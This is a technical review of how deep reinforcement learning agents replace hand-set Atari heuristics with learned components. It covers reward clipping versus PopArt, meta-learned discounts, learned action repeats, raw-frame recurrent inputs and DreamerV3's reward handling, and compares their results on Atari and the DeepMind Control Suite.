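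If every non-zero reward in a game is at least 1, clipping turns them all into 1, and the agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) give the reward for a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man as 25. Ten pellets are worth 250 points and a large ghost 1,600, but after clipping the pellets count for 10 and the ghost for 1, so an agent with time for only one of the two will choose the pellets. In their experiments, an agent with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets, while one that learned from the real rewards chased ghosts and scored higher.

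Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that reward clipping is a hidden form of domain knowledge. It assumes that counting rewards works nearly as well as adding them up, which is often true on Atari but may not be elsewhere.

Clipping doesn't fully solve the scaling problem either. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out that the size of the return also depends on how often rewards come and how well the agent plays. With a discount of 0.99, a clipped reward of 1 at every decision adds up to a return of 100, while the same reward once every hundred decisions gives an average return of about 1. If an agent improves from the second rate to the first, its targets become a hundred times larger, so no scale that a designer fixes in advance will suit it throughout training.

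### PopArt

PopArt leaves the rewards as they are and rescales what the critic has to predict. The agent keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns G:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βG  
ν ← (1 − β)ν + βG²  
σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here β is a small step size and ν is the running mean of the squared returns. The last layer of the critic produces a normalised prediction n = wx + b, where x is the output of the layer below. The real prediction is v = σn + μ. Training moves n towards (G − μ)/σ, which has a similar size in every game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues also used this scale when training the policy, multiplying the policy gradient by (G − μ)/σ − n instead of G − v.

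On its own, a change in μ and σ would alter v for every situation, including those where the prediction was already right. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

w′ = wσ/σ′  
b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Suppose w = 2, b = 1 and the input x is 3, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. The normalised and real predictions are both 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Larger returns then move μ to 5 and σ to 10. The new weight is 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 and the new bias is (1 × 1 + 0 − 5)/10 = −0.4. The normalised prediction becomes 0.2 × 3 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the real prediction is still 10 × 0.2 + 5 = 7. Without the adjustment to w and b, the real prediction would have jumped to 10 × 7 + 5 = 75. If the next return is 25, its normalised value is (25 − 5)/10 = 2, so the critic learns from an error of 1.8 instead of 18.

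Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether PopArt needs both to rescale the targets and to preserve the network's outputs. They trained a small network to read binary numbers up to 1,023 and output their value, but made every thousandth example 65,535. With ordinary training, the step size had to be so small to handle these outliers that the network hardly improved between them. Rescaling without preserving the outputs allowed a larger step size, but each outlier spoiled the predictions for the ordinary numbers. PopArt did much better than either.

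They also proved that the normalised target never exceeds √((1 − β)/β) in size if the agent updates μ and σ before it learns from the new return. Hessel and colleagues used β = 0.0003 in 2019, which gives a limit of about 58. A designer can therefore bound the critic's targets without knowing how a game is scored.

On Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of the gradient in each game. For 95% of the games, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with PopArt. Replacing clipping with PopArt in a variant of DQN gave scores at least as good in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was 0.4%. Scores rose sharply in some games, such as Centipede, and fell sharply in others, such as Video Pinball. PopArt fixed the scaling problem that clipping was meant to solve, but it also changed the agent's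 objective, and in some games the new objective was harder to learn from.

The benefit is much clearer when one network learns all 57 games at once. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues trained such a network on raw rewards and got a median human-normalised score of 0.3% without PopArt and 107.0% with it. With clipped rewards, the figures were 59.7% and 110.7%. Their version keeps a separate μ and σ for each game, so during training someone has to tell the system which game it is playing.

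### Learning the discount factor

An agent's performance is sensitive to the value of a fixed discount. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, used IMPALA, a large-scale actor-critic agent from DeepMind whose original discount was 0.99. Raising the discount to 0.995, which doubles the horizon from 100 decisions to 200, increased the median Atari score from 144.4% to 211.9% in tests that started from positions in human games.

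Xu and colleagues let the agent adjust the discount while it learns. Their method relies on the fact that the update rule is a smooth function of γ, so calculus can determine how a slightly different γ would have changed the updated agent. Each round has two steps:

1. The agent updates its parameters θ in the usual way, with returns that use the current γ. This gives new parameters θ′.
2. The agent measures how well the parameters θ′ do on the next stretch of experience, and moves γ in the direction that would have made them do better.

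If J′ stands for the performance in the second step, the direction comes from the chain rule:

∂J′/∂γ = (∂J′/∂θ′) × (∂θ′/∂γ)

This product is the meta-gradient. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ. At θ = 0 it moves right with probability one half, and a higher θ makes moving right more likely. The agent moves right and receives rewards of −1 and then 10. The critic had predicted a return of 2. With γ = 0.8 the return is −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7, which is 5 better than predicted. At θ = 0 the policy-gradient factor, ∇ log π, is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.01 the update adds 0.01 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.025 to θ. If γ had been 0.01 higher, the return would have been 0.1 higher and the update would have added another 0.0005, so the second factor in the formula is 0.0005/0.01 = 0.05.

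The agent then moves right again, and the undiscounted return exceeds the critic's prediction by 4, so a higher θ′ would have been better. The first factor is about 4 × 0.5 = 2. The meta-gradient is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the agent raises γ slightly. If the return had been 4 below the prediction, the meta-gradient would have been −0.1 and the agent would have lowered γ. The agent raises γ when looking further ahead would have strengthened a choice that turned out well.

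Xu and colleagues update the agent on one stretch of experience and judge the update on another, because a lucky reward could otherwise make a bad update look good. This doesn't require additional play, since each stretch can be used for learning in one round and for judging in another.

Learning the discount γ also raised two practical problems. First, γ must stay between 0 and 1, so the agent adjusts a number x instead, with γ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is then 1 + eˣ, and adding 0.1 to x lengthens a long horizon by about 10%, whether it was 100 decisions or 1,000. Second, the critic's predictions go out of date when γ changes, because they refer to returns calculated with the old γ. Xu and colleagues gave γ to the network as an extra input so that it could learn predictions for different discounts. Without that input, the median score fell from 267.9% to 183%, below the 211.9%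 of the agent with a fixed, tuned discount.

The method accounts for a discount's effect only one update ahead, so it ignores the later benefit of a discount that slows learning now but helps much later. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that later versions that accounted for several updates could do better.

Xu and colleagues still needed a hand-set discount to judge performance in the second step. The median score was 233.2% when this discount was 0.99 and 267.9% when it was 0.995. Hessel and colleagues set it to 1, so that the agent adjusts γ according to the undiscounted total reward. They used the same procedure to adjust λ, which sets how much the return estimate relies on real rewards versus the critic's predictions.

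The undiscounted return is a noisy signal, and agents that learn from it directly tend to do badly. Here it affects only two slowly changing numbers, so much of the noise probably averages out. The measure is also less long-term than "undiscounted" suggests, because each adjustment uses only 15 decisions of experience. If the critic's prediction stands in for everything after that, as in Xu and colleagues' method, that part may still be discounted.

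The choice of what to optimise matters because an agent that set γ only to reduce its critic's error could shrink γ until there was almost nothing left to predict. *AdaGamma* (2026), which learns a different discount for each situation, reports that naive discount learning degenerates, and adds a separate objective to prevent this. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, combine several horizons and adapt the mixture so that the agent can cope when its task changes. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Xu and colleagues' two-step scheme, but to train a different setting, a coefficient in the policy's update.

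### Losing a life

Ending the episode when the player loses a life amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 at that moment. The agent ignores any reward after the loss, so it learns to avoid losing lives. This is harder to learn without the heuristic, because in a game with five lives the player may keep scoring as before after losing the first.

The heuristic also misrepresents the game, since an agent trained this way can't learn how losing a life affects the rest of the game. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes Google's software for Atari experiments, reports that the heuristic helps in some of the simpler games, but cites earlier work in which it hurt performance in others. Machado and colleagues recommend against it because it uses game-specific information and its value is doubtful. Castro found that the setting can greatly change DQN's scores, yet two popular libraries turn it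 on by default and two others leave it off.

Hessel and colleagues removed the heuristic from their adaptive agent without replacing it. The agent never receives the number of lives as a signal, so it has to learn from the rewards and the screen how much a life is worth.

### Choosing how long to repeat an action

Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and moving left for one frame more or less rarely makes a difference. The predicted returns of the available actions are therefore almost equal, and small errors can put them in the wrong order. Repeating each action for four frames widens the gap between good and bad choices and lets the network run only a quarter as often.

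Repeating actions also helps exploration. An agent that picks left or right at random on every frame is typically about 8 steps from where it started after 60 frames. If it repeats each action for four frames, it makes 15 random choices of four steps each and typically ends up about 15 steps away. But no fixed repeat length suits a whole game, because the agent can repeat actions for longer when crossing an empty screen than when dodging a bullet.

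An early solution, Dynamic Action Repetition, gives the agent a short and a long version of every action, though people still choose the two lengths. *Learning to Repeat* (Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran, 2017) added a second policy that chooses the duration. Hessel and colleagues used a similar design, in which the network outputs one set of probabilities for the action and another for its duration, from 1 to 6 frames. The agent samples an action and a duration, repeats the action for that many frames, and then chooses again.

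Both policies learn from the same result. In Sharma and colleagues' actor-critic version, the quantity to increase is

[log π_A(a|s) + log π_C(c|s)] × advantage

where a is the action, c is the duration and the advantage is how much the return exceeded the critic's prediction. If moving left for 5 frames went better than expected, both "left" and "5 frames" become more likely in that situation.

Separate policies for actions and durations keep the network small. With 18 joystick actions and 6 durations, it needs 18 + 6 = 24 outputs instead of one for each of the 18 × 6 = 108 combinations. But the agent then chooses the action and duration independently, as *TempoRL* (2021) notes about Sharma and colleagues' method. If it is undecided between a long move to the left and a short burst of fire, it can't link the long duration to moving and the short one to firing.

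The agent also cannot interrupt an action once it has chosen the duration. *Select before Act* (2025) calls such methods open-loop and contrasts them with closed-loop methods, which decide at every step whether to continue the previous action. Closed-loop methods react better to emergencies, but they have to process every observation, so they save less computation. Hessel and colleagues' agent repeats an action for at most six frames, so it never goes more than a tenth of a second without observing the game.

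### Learning from raw frames

The standard preprocessing solves three problems in advance. Shrinking each image and removing its colour cuts it from 100,800 numbers to 7,056. Stacking four images shows motion, since you can't tell from a single image of Pong which way the ball is travelling. The third problem is flicker, because Atari games sometimes drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow glow of a 1970s television to hide the gaps. An agent that looked at only every fourth frame might never see such an object, so the preprocessing combines the last two frames, keeping the brighter value of each pixel.

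Hessel and colleagues gave their agent one raw colour frame after each choice of action, with no shrinking, stacking or merging. Two convolutional layers process the image with 5 × 5 filters that move five pixels at a time, so the first layer reduces the frame to a 42 × 32 grid. A layer of 256 units follows, then an LSTM (long short-term memory) of the same size.

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which stores a set of numbers and updates them with every new observation. Its output depends on those numbers as well as on the current image. Without being explicitly programmed to, it can learn to store where the ball was and compare that with where the ball is now, or to retain an object that has flickered out of view. Training traces errors in later predictions and choices back through the earlier steps and adjusts what the network stores to reduce those errors.

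That tracing is limited to the stretch of decisions used in training. Hessel and colleagues used stretches of 150 decisions, and longer stretches needed more computer memory. If an event first matters 500 decisions later, this kind of training does not directly teach the network to remember it.

Some recurrent agents keep the old pipeline. The agent in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) has an LSTM but still takes a stack of four grey images as input, because the stack helps it learn about motion quickly. The designers also enlarge the latest 84 × 84 image to 224 × 224 for a vision network trained on colour photographs.

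### How the settings interact

Changing one heuristic can change the effect of another. With γ fixed at 0.99, dropping the four-frame repeat cuts the horizon from about 400 frames to about 100, or from 6.7 seconds to 1.7. A reward five seconds away is 75 decisions away with the repeat and counts for 0.99⁷⁵ = 47% of its value, but without the repeat it is 300 decisions away and counts for only 5%. Comparing agents with and without the repeat at the same γ therefore also compares two different objectives.

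Repeating actions also affects how much time the stacked images cover. When each action is repeated for four frames, a stack of four images covers the last 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second. Without repeats, it covers four frames, in which most objects have hardly moved. Castro varied the number of repeated frames and the number of stacked frames for DQN on five games, and both had a large effect on its scores.

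Removing reward clipping can make a hand-set discount more harmful. In Time Pilot, van Hasselt and colleagues' PopArt agent, trained on unclipped rewards, learned to shoot the mothership, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards shot at everything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the short horizon is partly to blame, because with γ = 0.99 both agents account for only the next dozen or so seconds. The PopArt agent's value estimates therefore included the points for the mothership but not the dangers of the later levels.

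Tuning all of these settings by hand quickly becomes impractical. Four candidate action repeats, four discounts and three step sizes make 48 combinations. Each full evaluation on Atari takes 91 billion frames, so testing every combination would take more than 4 trillion.

A learned discount can adjust automatically when the action repeat changes. But if the repeat is also learned, discounting once per decision gives the agent an incentive to choose longer repeats even when they don't improve its play, because later rewards then arrive after fewer decisions and are discounted less. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by discounting once per frame, so a reward that arrives after three actions of six frames each is multiplied by γ¹⁸ rather than γ³.

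### Settings the adaptive parts still need

| Learned part | What Hessel and colleagues still set by hand |
|---|---|
| PopArt | Step size β of 0.0003; limits of 0.0001 and 1,000,000 on σ |
| Discount factor | Meta-learning rate of 0.001; a discount of 1 for the judge; 15 decisions of experience per adjustment |
| Action repeat | Maximum of 6 frames |
| Recurrent state | Size and spacing of the filters; 256 memory units; training stretches of 150 decisions |

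The researchers also ran 16 copies of each game in parallel and capped the size of every gradient. Running parallel copies is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

Most of the settings in the table assume less about a game than the heuristics they replaced. For example, PopArt replaces clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, which assumes something about what the points mean, with a step size that determines how quickly the agent forgets old returns. A step size of 0.0003 averages over roughly the last 3,300 returns, whatever units the game scores in.

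Even so, the best value varies. It was about 0.3 in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiment with binary numbers, but they used 0.0001 on Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) used 0.001 with much tighter limits on σ, and described these as sensible, untuned defaults.

The maximum repeat depends most directly on the task. Six frames last a tenth of a second on Atari, but in a simulator with longer time steps, six steps could be long enough for a robot to fall over. *TARC* (2025), a method that lets a robot choose both a movement and its duration, has a similar maximum that its designers have to pick.

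The meta-learning rate is also connected to Atari, though less obviously. Xu and colleagues had chosen the same value, 0.001, by a search on six Atari games, including Pong and Breakout. The adaptive agent therefore still contained some information about the benchmark. To see how much this mattered, Hessel and colleagues had to test the agent outside Atari with its settings unchanged.

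## Did the learned parts match the hand-set ones, on Atari and on new tasks?

On Atari, most of the learned parts did about as well as the heuristics they replaced, but PopArt did worse overall than reward clipping. Hessel and colleagues then trained an agent with the learned parts on simulated physical tasks, without changing its settings. It did much better than an agent with the usual Atari heuristics. This result matters more for the case against built-in knowledge, but it is harder to interpret because all the parts changed at once.

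### Three toy problems

Hessel and colleagues started with problems small enough that they could try many values of each setting. They trained a simple actor-critic agent, without a neural network, for 5,000 steps and measured its average reward per step over 20 runs.

The first problem was the row of nine positions, where an agent that adjusted its own discount matched the best fixed values and an undiscounted agent did badly. This problem is rather unfair to the undiscounted agent. A step to the right gives a reward of 2d/9, where d is the distance from the left end. Near the right end this is more than 1, while a step back loses only 1, so an agent can increase its total forever by going back and forth. That averages less than half a point per step, compared with more than 3 for walking straight to the end. An agent that maximises the undiscounted total is therefore not maximising the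 average reward that the researchers measured.

For the second problem, Hessel and colleagues fixed the discount at 0.8 and multiplied every reward on the same row by a constant. The ordinary agent's performance fell quickly as the constant moved away from 1 in either direction. The agent with PopArt performed better across several orders of magnitude of the constant. They acknowledge that choosing a new step size for each scale would also have worked in such a small problem.

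The third problem was a ring of 11 positions, numbered 0 to 10. One action moved the agent forward one position and the other left it in place. The only reward, 100, came from choosing to stay at position 10. An agent that repeated every action 10 times got from position 0 to position 10 with one choice, and with 5 repeats it needed two. With 6 repeats it landed on 6, 1, 7, 2, 8, 3, 9, 4 and then 10, which took nine choices and almost five laps. A small change in a hand-set number can therefore make the problem much harder. An agent that could choose any number of repeats up to 10 soon found a suitable one and did about as well as the best fixed setting.

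Hessel and colleagues built these problems to expose the weaknesses of fixed settings. The problems show that a fixed setting can fail badly, but not how often this happens in tasks people care about.

### One part at a time on Atari

Hessel and colleagues trained a separate neural-network agent for each of the 57 Atari games, with 8 random starting points and 16 parallel copies per game. They compared the fully adaptive agent with pairs of versions that each had only one learned part switched off. One version in each pair used DQN's heuristic in place of that part, while the other had no replacement and faced that aspect of the game as it was.

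| Part | Learned version against the heuristic | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Action repeat | Almost as good as always repeating for 4 frames | Competitive for the first 100 million frames, then levelled off |
| Discount factor | Slightly better than the tuned value | Very poor overall |
| Reward scale | Clearly worse than clipping overall, but much better in some games | Very poor overall |
| Input | Recurrent network on raw frames did better than the standard preprocessing | Also worse than the recurrent network |

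Hessel and colleagues published the overall results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so "slightly" and "clearly" are hard to quantify. Still, the last two columns differ greatly for the discount and the reward scale. The agent needed some form of discounting and some way to handle large rewards, but a person did not need to choose the discount or a clipping range.

The undiscounted agent's results were otherwise very poor, but it scored higher in Bowling than Rainbow and Ape-X, two of DeepMind's strongest agents at the time. Whether an agent fails on raw rewards also depends on its other parts. Hessel and colleagues' version failed even though it capped its gradients and used RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts the size of each parameter's updates to its recent gradients. But in the *Return-based Scaling* experiments, an R2D2 agent with a different optimiser, Adam, learned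 from raw rewards about as well as a version that rescaled its errors. The researchers think Adam was the main reason, and R2D2's designers had already tuned the agent for Atari. Rescaling helped a great deal when the same network had to learn ten value functions with different discounts and reward scales.

Action repeats were less essential. Agents that chose a new action on every frame learned steadily in games such as Ice Hockey, James Bond and Robotank and then quite abruptly stopped improving. Hessel and colleagues suspect that these agents explored too little. The agents also needed more computing time.

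The input comparison changed both the images and the network, since the agent with the standard preprocessing had no memory. The result shows that a learned memory can replace the hand-made stack of frames. Raw frames may still be no better than preprocessed ones, because a recurrent network might have done even better on the small grey images.

The Atari experiments tested each heuristic alongside three learned parts, and the paper doesn't report how an agent with all of the heuristics did on the 57 games. Because the settings affect one another, we can't add up the results of the single swaps to find how much all the heuristics together would help or hurt on Atari.

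### Why clipping still won

PopArt controls the size of the updates, as clipping does, but doesn't change the agent's goal. Clipping makes the agent aim to score often instead of collecting points, which Hessel and colleagues suggest helps in many Atari games, perhaps by improving exploration or making the agent more cautious. In Centipede and several other games, however, the agent with clipped rewards got stuck in a poor strategy and PopArt scored much higher.

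The earlier multi-task experiments by Hessel, Soyer and colleagues separate the two effects better because they used PopArt with both clipped and raw rewards. Their single network for all 57 games had almost the same median score with either. Changing the goal made little difference there, so its value may depend on the agent. Alternatively, PopArt may control the updates less well than clipping does in the 2019 agent, which would also explain why clipping did better there.

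In later comparisons, clipping mostly did better. In *Return-based Scaling*, an R2D2 agent trained on a billion frames per game had a considerably higher mean score with clipping than with PopArt or two other scaling methods, though the researchers ran each game only once. They explain that counting rewards, as clipping does, happens to suit the design of many Atari games, but can make the real task impossible to solve in Bowling and Skiing. They also found that the PopArt agent's performance repeatedly collapsed in Asterix. The game's score counter goes back to zero at a million points, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. This made PopArt's scale jump, because it adapts quickly to recent returns.

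Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, tested the question with a different algorithm and different scaling methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Sullivan and colleagues added five techniques from DreamerV3, an agent designed to work in many domains with fixed settings. The most useful one compresses the critic's targets with the formula

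symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns a return of 10 into 2.4 and a return of 1,000 into 6.9. On the 57 Atari games without clipping, PPO with all five techniques did far better than plain PPO and recovered most of the performance of PPO with clipping. It remained slightly behind. When the rewards were already clipped, the techniques gave no improvement.

The main evidence against an advantage for clipping comes from *DNA* (2022), which reports that clipping rewards was no better than normalising them, either for PPO or for a new variant with separate policy and value networks. Those agents played only five games, so this evidence is much weaker than the comparisons on all 57.

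Designers of large Atari agents did move away from clipping, but usually not to PopArt. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compressing the targets had become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards, and the strongest agent of the time, DeepMind's Agent57, used it. MuZero also compresses its targets. The compression formula is still set by hand and doesn't adapt to the game, but it makes broader assumptions than clipping, and this apparently worked well enough.

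### How far the learned discounts differed

The adaptive agent learned very different horizons in different games. In Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) rose to almost 1,000 decisions or more. In Surround and Double Dunk, the agent lowered the discount γ during training. Each decision lasts one to six frames, so 1,000 decisions cover between 17 and 100 seconds of play. An agent with the usual discount of 0.99 and four-frame repeats looks about 7 seconds ahead in every game. The learned values of λ, which balances real rewards against the critic's predictions, also differed widely.

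The scores give only mild support for reading these values as the right horizon for each game, since the learned discount did just slightly better than one fixed value for all games. Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) used meta-gradients to adjust many more settings in the DeepMind agent they describe in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*. They warn that such curves show that the settings adapt, but don't show that adapting helps. In their agent, the main discount usually drifted towards 0.995, the value they had set by hand for judging the updates. A learned discount can thus reflect the value its designers chose for judging updates as well as what the game requires.

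### The same settings on 28 new tasks

To test generality, Hessel and colleagues ran the adaptive agent and an agent with all the Atari heuristics on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both agents learned each task from scratch, so only their design and settings carried over from Atari. The researchers had to remove the convolutional layers, because the observations are lists of numbers, not images, and make the policy output the mean and variance of a continuous action. They again used 16 parallel copies and 8 random starting points.

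The adaptive agent did much better on average. Hessel and colleagues show learning curves for the ten tasks with the largest differences between the agents, and the adaptive agent was equal or better on all ten. On the other tasks it was rarely worse.

It also had a higher average than A3C, a version of the same actor-critic method with asynchronous updates, although A3C scored higher on a few tasks. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, had tuned A3C for these tasks, whereas the agent that beat it had no such tuning. But A3C was a modest baseline. Averaging Tassa and colleagues' results over the 28 tasks gives A3C about 209 points out of 1,000 after 100 million steps. DDPG, an actor-critic method designed for continuous actions, averages 641, and its successor D4PG averages 830. On the three tasks with a simulated humanoid, A3C scored between 1 and 6 points. Tassa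 and colleagues used one group of settings for all tasks and did not search exhaustively, so A3C could probably have done better.

The comparison with A3C therefore shows that the adaptive agent was a reasonable actor-critic agent on unfamiliar tasks, but not that general methods could match the best specialised ones there.

### Which part made the difference?

Hessel and colleagues conclude that several common heuristics "already harm the generality of our methods". Their experiment supports this for the heuristics taken together. They did not repeat the tests that swapped one heuristic at a time on the control tasks, so it is unclear which heuristic caused the harm, or whether one learned part produced most of the gain.

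Reward clipping seems to be ruled out as a cause, because the rewards at each step already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them to between −1 and 1 changes nothing. But Atari software commonly adds up the rewards during a repeated action before clipping the total. If the heuristic agent did this with four-step repeats, rewards of 0.3 and 0.9 per step would both have become 1, and the agent could not have told mediocre performance from good. The paper does not specify whether the agent clipped rewards before or after adding them up. If it clipped the totals, clipping and action repeats together could have caused much of its poor performance.

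PopArt could help even if clipping did no harm. Returns still differ in size between a task that gives reward on almost every step and one that gives it only at the goal, and PopArt adjusts for this. The evidence from other agents is mixed. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) tested value normalisation on five other simulated bodies. It was crucial for two, helped slightly with two more and clearly hurt the fifth. Sullivan and colleagues found that none of their scaling techniques improved PPO on 35 Control Suite tasks, and that using them all made it somewhat worse. But PPO already normalises the size of its policy updates, so these techniques had less to add than they would for a plain A2C agent.

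The learned discount is a less likely explanation. Tassa and colleagues' DDPG agent used a fixed discount of 0.99 and did far better than A3C, so that value can work on these tasks. *Online Hyper-parameter Tuning in Off-policy Learning via Evolutionary Strategies* (2020) also found no significant gain from adapting the discount of TD3, another method for continuous control. But DDPG and TD3 are different kinds of agent from the heuristic agent, and neither repeated its actions as that agent did.

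A learned memory should not matter much either, since in all but one of the tasks a single observation is enough to work out the full state. That leaves the action repeat, though there is little direct evidence about it. Holding the same force for four steps might make it harder to balance a pole, while a learned repeat can drop to a single step.

The step size complicates all of these explanations. Hessel and colleagues had chosen 0.001 on Atari, using an early version of the agent with no adaptive parts, and then checked that it still worked as they added them. Tassa and colleagues tried seven step sizes for A3C on the control tasks, including 0.001, and settled on 0.00005, which they reduced to zero during training. Other details of the optimisers differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a step size twenty times larger may well have been wrong for the control tasks, and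 the adaptive agent may just have been less harmed by it.

If so, the learned parts still helped, because an agent that tolerates a poor step size needs less tuning. But the heuristics weren't necessarily unsuitable, since the heuristic agent might have caught up with a new step size. Hessel and colleagues ruled out such tuning because they wanted to know how well the agents work on new tasks without adjustment. Finding the cause would require swapping the parts one at a time and trying several step sizes. Each variant would take 28 × 8 = 224 runs, about half as many as on Atari.

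Hessel and colleagues accept that other inductive biases may be useful, and they leave the advantage of clipping as an open problem. They also acknowledge that their agent still relies on parallel copies of the environment and that its memory can learn only over a limited stretch of time. They recommend dropping the heuristics from Atari research because the heuristics are not essential for competitive scores and can hide weaknesses in the learning algorithm. That advice is well supported for the discount, the action repeat and the preprocessing, but dropping clipping still hurt performance.

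### A later test of self-tuned settings

The closest follow-up is by Zahavy and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers. Their agent extends IMPALA and adjusts the discount, λ, the weights of the different parts of the loss and a correction for slightly outdated experience. The fullest version also learns extra policies and value functions as practice tasks. After 200 million frames, the median Atari score was 364%, compared with 243% for IMPALA with fixed settings. Scores rose consistently as the agent adjusted more settings. However, the version that learned only the discount and λ scored lower than Xu and colleagues had reported for the same two settings.

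On the control tasks, self-tuning raised the mean score from 217 to 389 after 30 million steps. The comparison was cleaner than the one in 2019 because both agents shared the same basic design, but the test was easier because Zahavy and colleagues chose a new learning rate and a new discount for judging updates on these tasks. The result is good evidence that self-tuning helps outside Atari, but it doesn't show that an agent with unchanged Atari settings does well there. On Atari, their agent still shrank the frames and converted them to greyscale.

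Zahavy and colleagues also measured how much the remaining hand-set values mattered. In five Atari games, they varied either the discount used for judging or the weight on the critic's error, and made the same changes to the corresponding settings in IMPALA. The self-tuning agent did better than IMPALA in 72% of cases when they varied the discount and 80% when they varied the critic's weight. In James Bond and Chopper Command, lowering either value hurt both agents, but hurt the self-tuning agent less.

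## Can one agent with fixed settings learn in very different domains?

When Zahavy and colleagues moved their self-tuning agent from Atari to the control tasks, they chose a new learning rate for it. A stricter test of generality is to train one algorithm from scratch on many kinds of task without changing its hyperparameters (the settings people choose before training). Hessel and colleagues tried this in 2019 with two domains. DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind agent, has since been tested this way on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, and it usually matched or beat agents specialised for them. However, a few of its settings still varied between domains, and other researchers have found control tasks that it fails to learn.

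### How DreamerV3 learns

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent with an actor, a critic and a world model that predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. DreamerV3 uses the world model to generate practice experience for the actor and critic. MuZero also learns a model, but it searches with its model before every move, while DreamerV3 doesn't search when it plays.

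At each step, an encoder compresses the observation into a short code zₜ, and a recurrent network updates a memory hₜ:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The model predicts the code zₜ from the memory alone. It uses the memory and the code together to predict the reward, the observation, and whether the episode continues. Because it can predict the next code, it can run without observations by feeding each predicted code back in. Given five images of a maze and a list of actions, it predicted the next 45 frames.

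To practise, the agent starts from a moment in its stored experience. The actor chooses an action and the model predicts the next state and reward, repeating for about 15 steps. The critic estimates the return after the last step. The actor and critic then learn from the imagined sequence much as A2C learns from a real one. The discount is 0.997 in every domain, the same as MuZero's on Atari.

Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different setting for each kind of image. Training pushes the encoder towards codes that are easy to predict. This helps in detailed 3D scenes, but it can make the codes leave out a ball only a few pixels wide. DreamerV3 gives this pressure a small weight and switches it off whenever the prediction error falls below a fixed threshold. In ablations on 14 tasks, this mattered most of the techniques for making learning robust.

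### Handling rewards of any size

Symlog, the logarithmic formula that Sullivan and colleagues added to PPO, comes from DreamerV3. It turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, keeps the sign of negative numbers, and leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. The formula is exactly reversible, so unlike clipping, it keeps small and large rewards distinct.

Compression distorts predictions when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a situation leads to a return of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability. The correct prediction is 500. A network trained with squared error on the compressed values, 0 and 6.9, would learn their average, which converts back to only about 31.

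For rewards and returns, DreamerV3 therefore predicts probabilities for a fixed set of values, which are close together near zero and increasingly far apart further out. If two neighbouring values were 8 and 12, a return of 9 would become a target of 75% on 8 and 25% on 12. The prediction is the average of the original values, weighted by their probabilities, so compression no longer distorts it. The size of each update depends only on the probabilities, so a return of a million does not cause a huge update.

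The actor needs a separate correction, because it earns a small bonus for acting randomly, with a fixed weight of 0.0003. Without rescaling, this bonus would be negligible in a game with large scores and could dominate in one with small scores. DreamerV3 divides the actor's learning signal as follows:

(R − v) / max(1, S)

R is the return, v is the critic's prediction, and S is a running average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. The agent divides R − v by S, or by 1 if S is less than 1. If most returns lie between 200 and 700, S is 500, and a result 50 points better than predicted becomes 0.1. If most lie between 0 and 0.2, the divisor is 1, because dividing by 0.2 would magnify the critic's random errors when the agent has found few rewards and still needs to explore. Using percentiles also limits the effect of a single extreme return, such as the one caused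 by the score reset that disrupted PopArt in Asterix.

### Results against specialised agents

| Domain | Experience per task | Comparison with specialised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | 200 million frames | Beat MuZero, Rainbow and IQN |
| Atari100k, 26 of the games | 400,000 frames | Beat several agents, but EfficientZero kept the best score |
| ProcGen, 16 games with random levels | 50 million frames | Beat PPG and Rainbow |
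| DMLab, 30 tasks in 3D worlds | 100 million frames | Beat IMPALA and R2D2+, which had 1 billion |
| Control Suite, 20 tasks, from body measurements | 1 million steps | Matched DMPO and TD-MPC2 |
| Control Suite, the same 20 tasks, from images | 1 million steps | Beat DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |
| BSuite, 23 small diagnostic tasks | Varies | Beat Bootstrapped DQN |

The eighth domain is the video game Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues also ran PPO with one set of settings chosen to work well across domains, and DreamerV3 beat it in every domain. However, PPO ran about ten times faster than DreamerV3 did at its Atari training rate, so the comparison did not give both agents equal computation.

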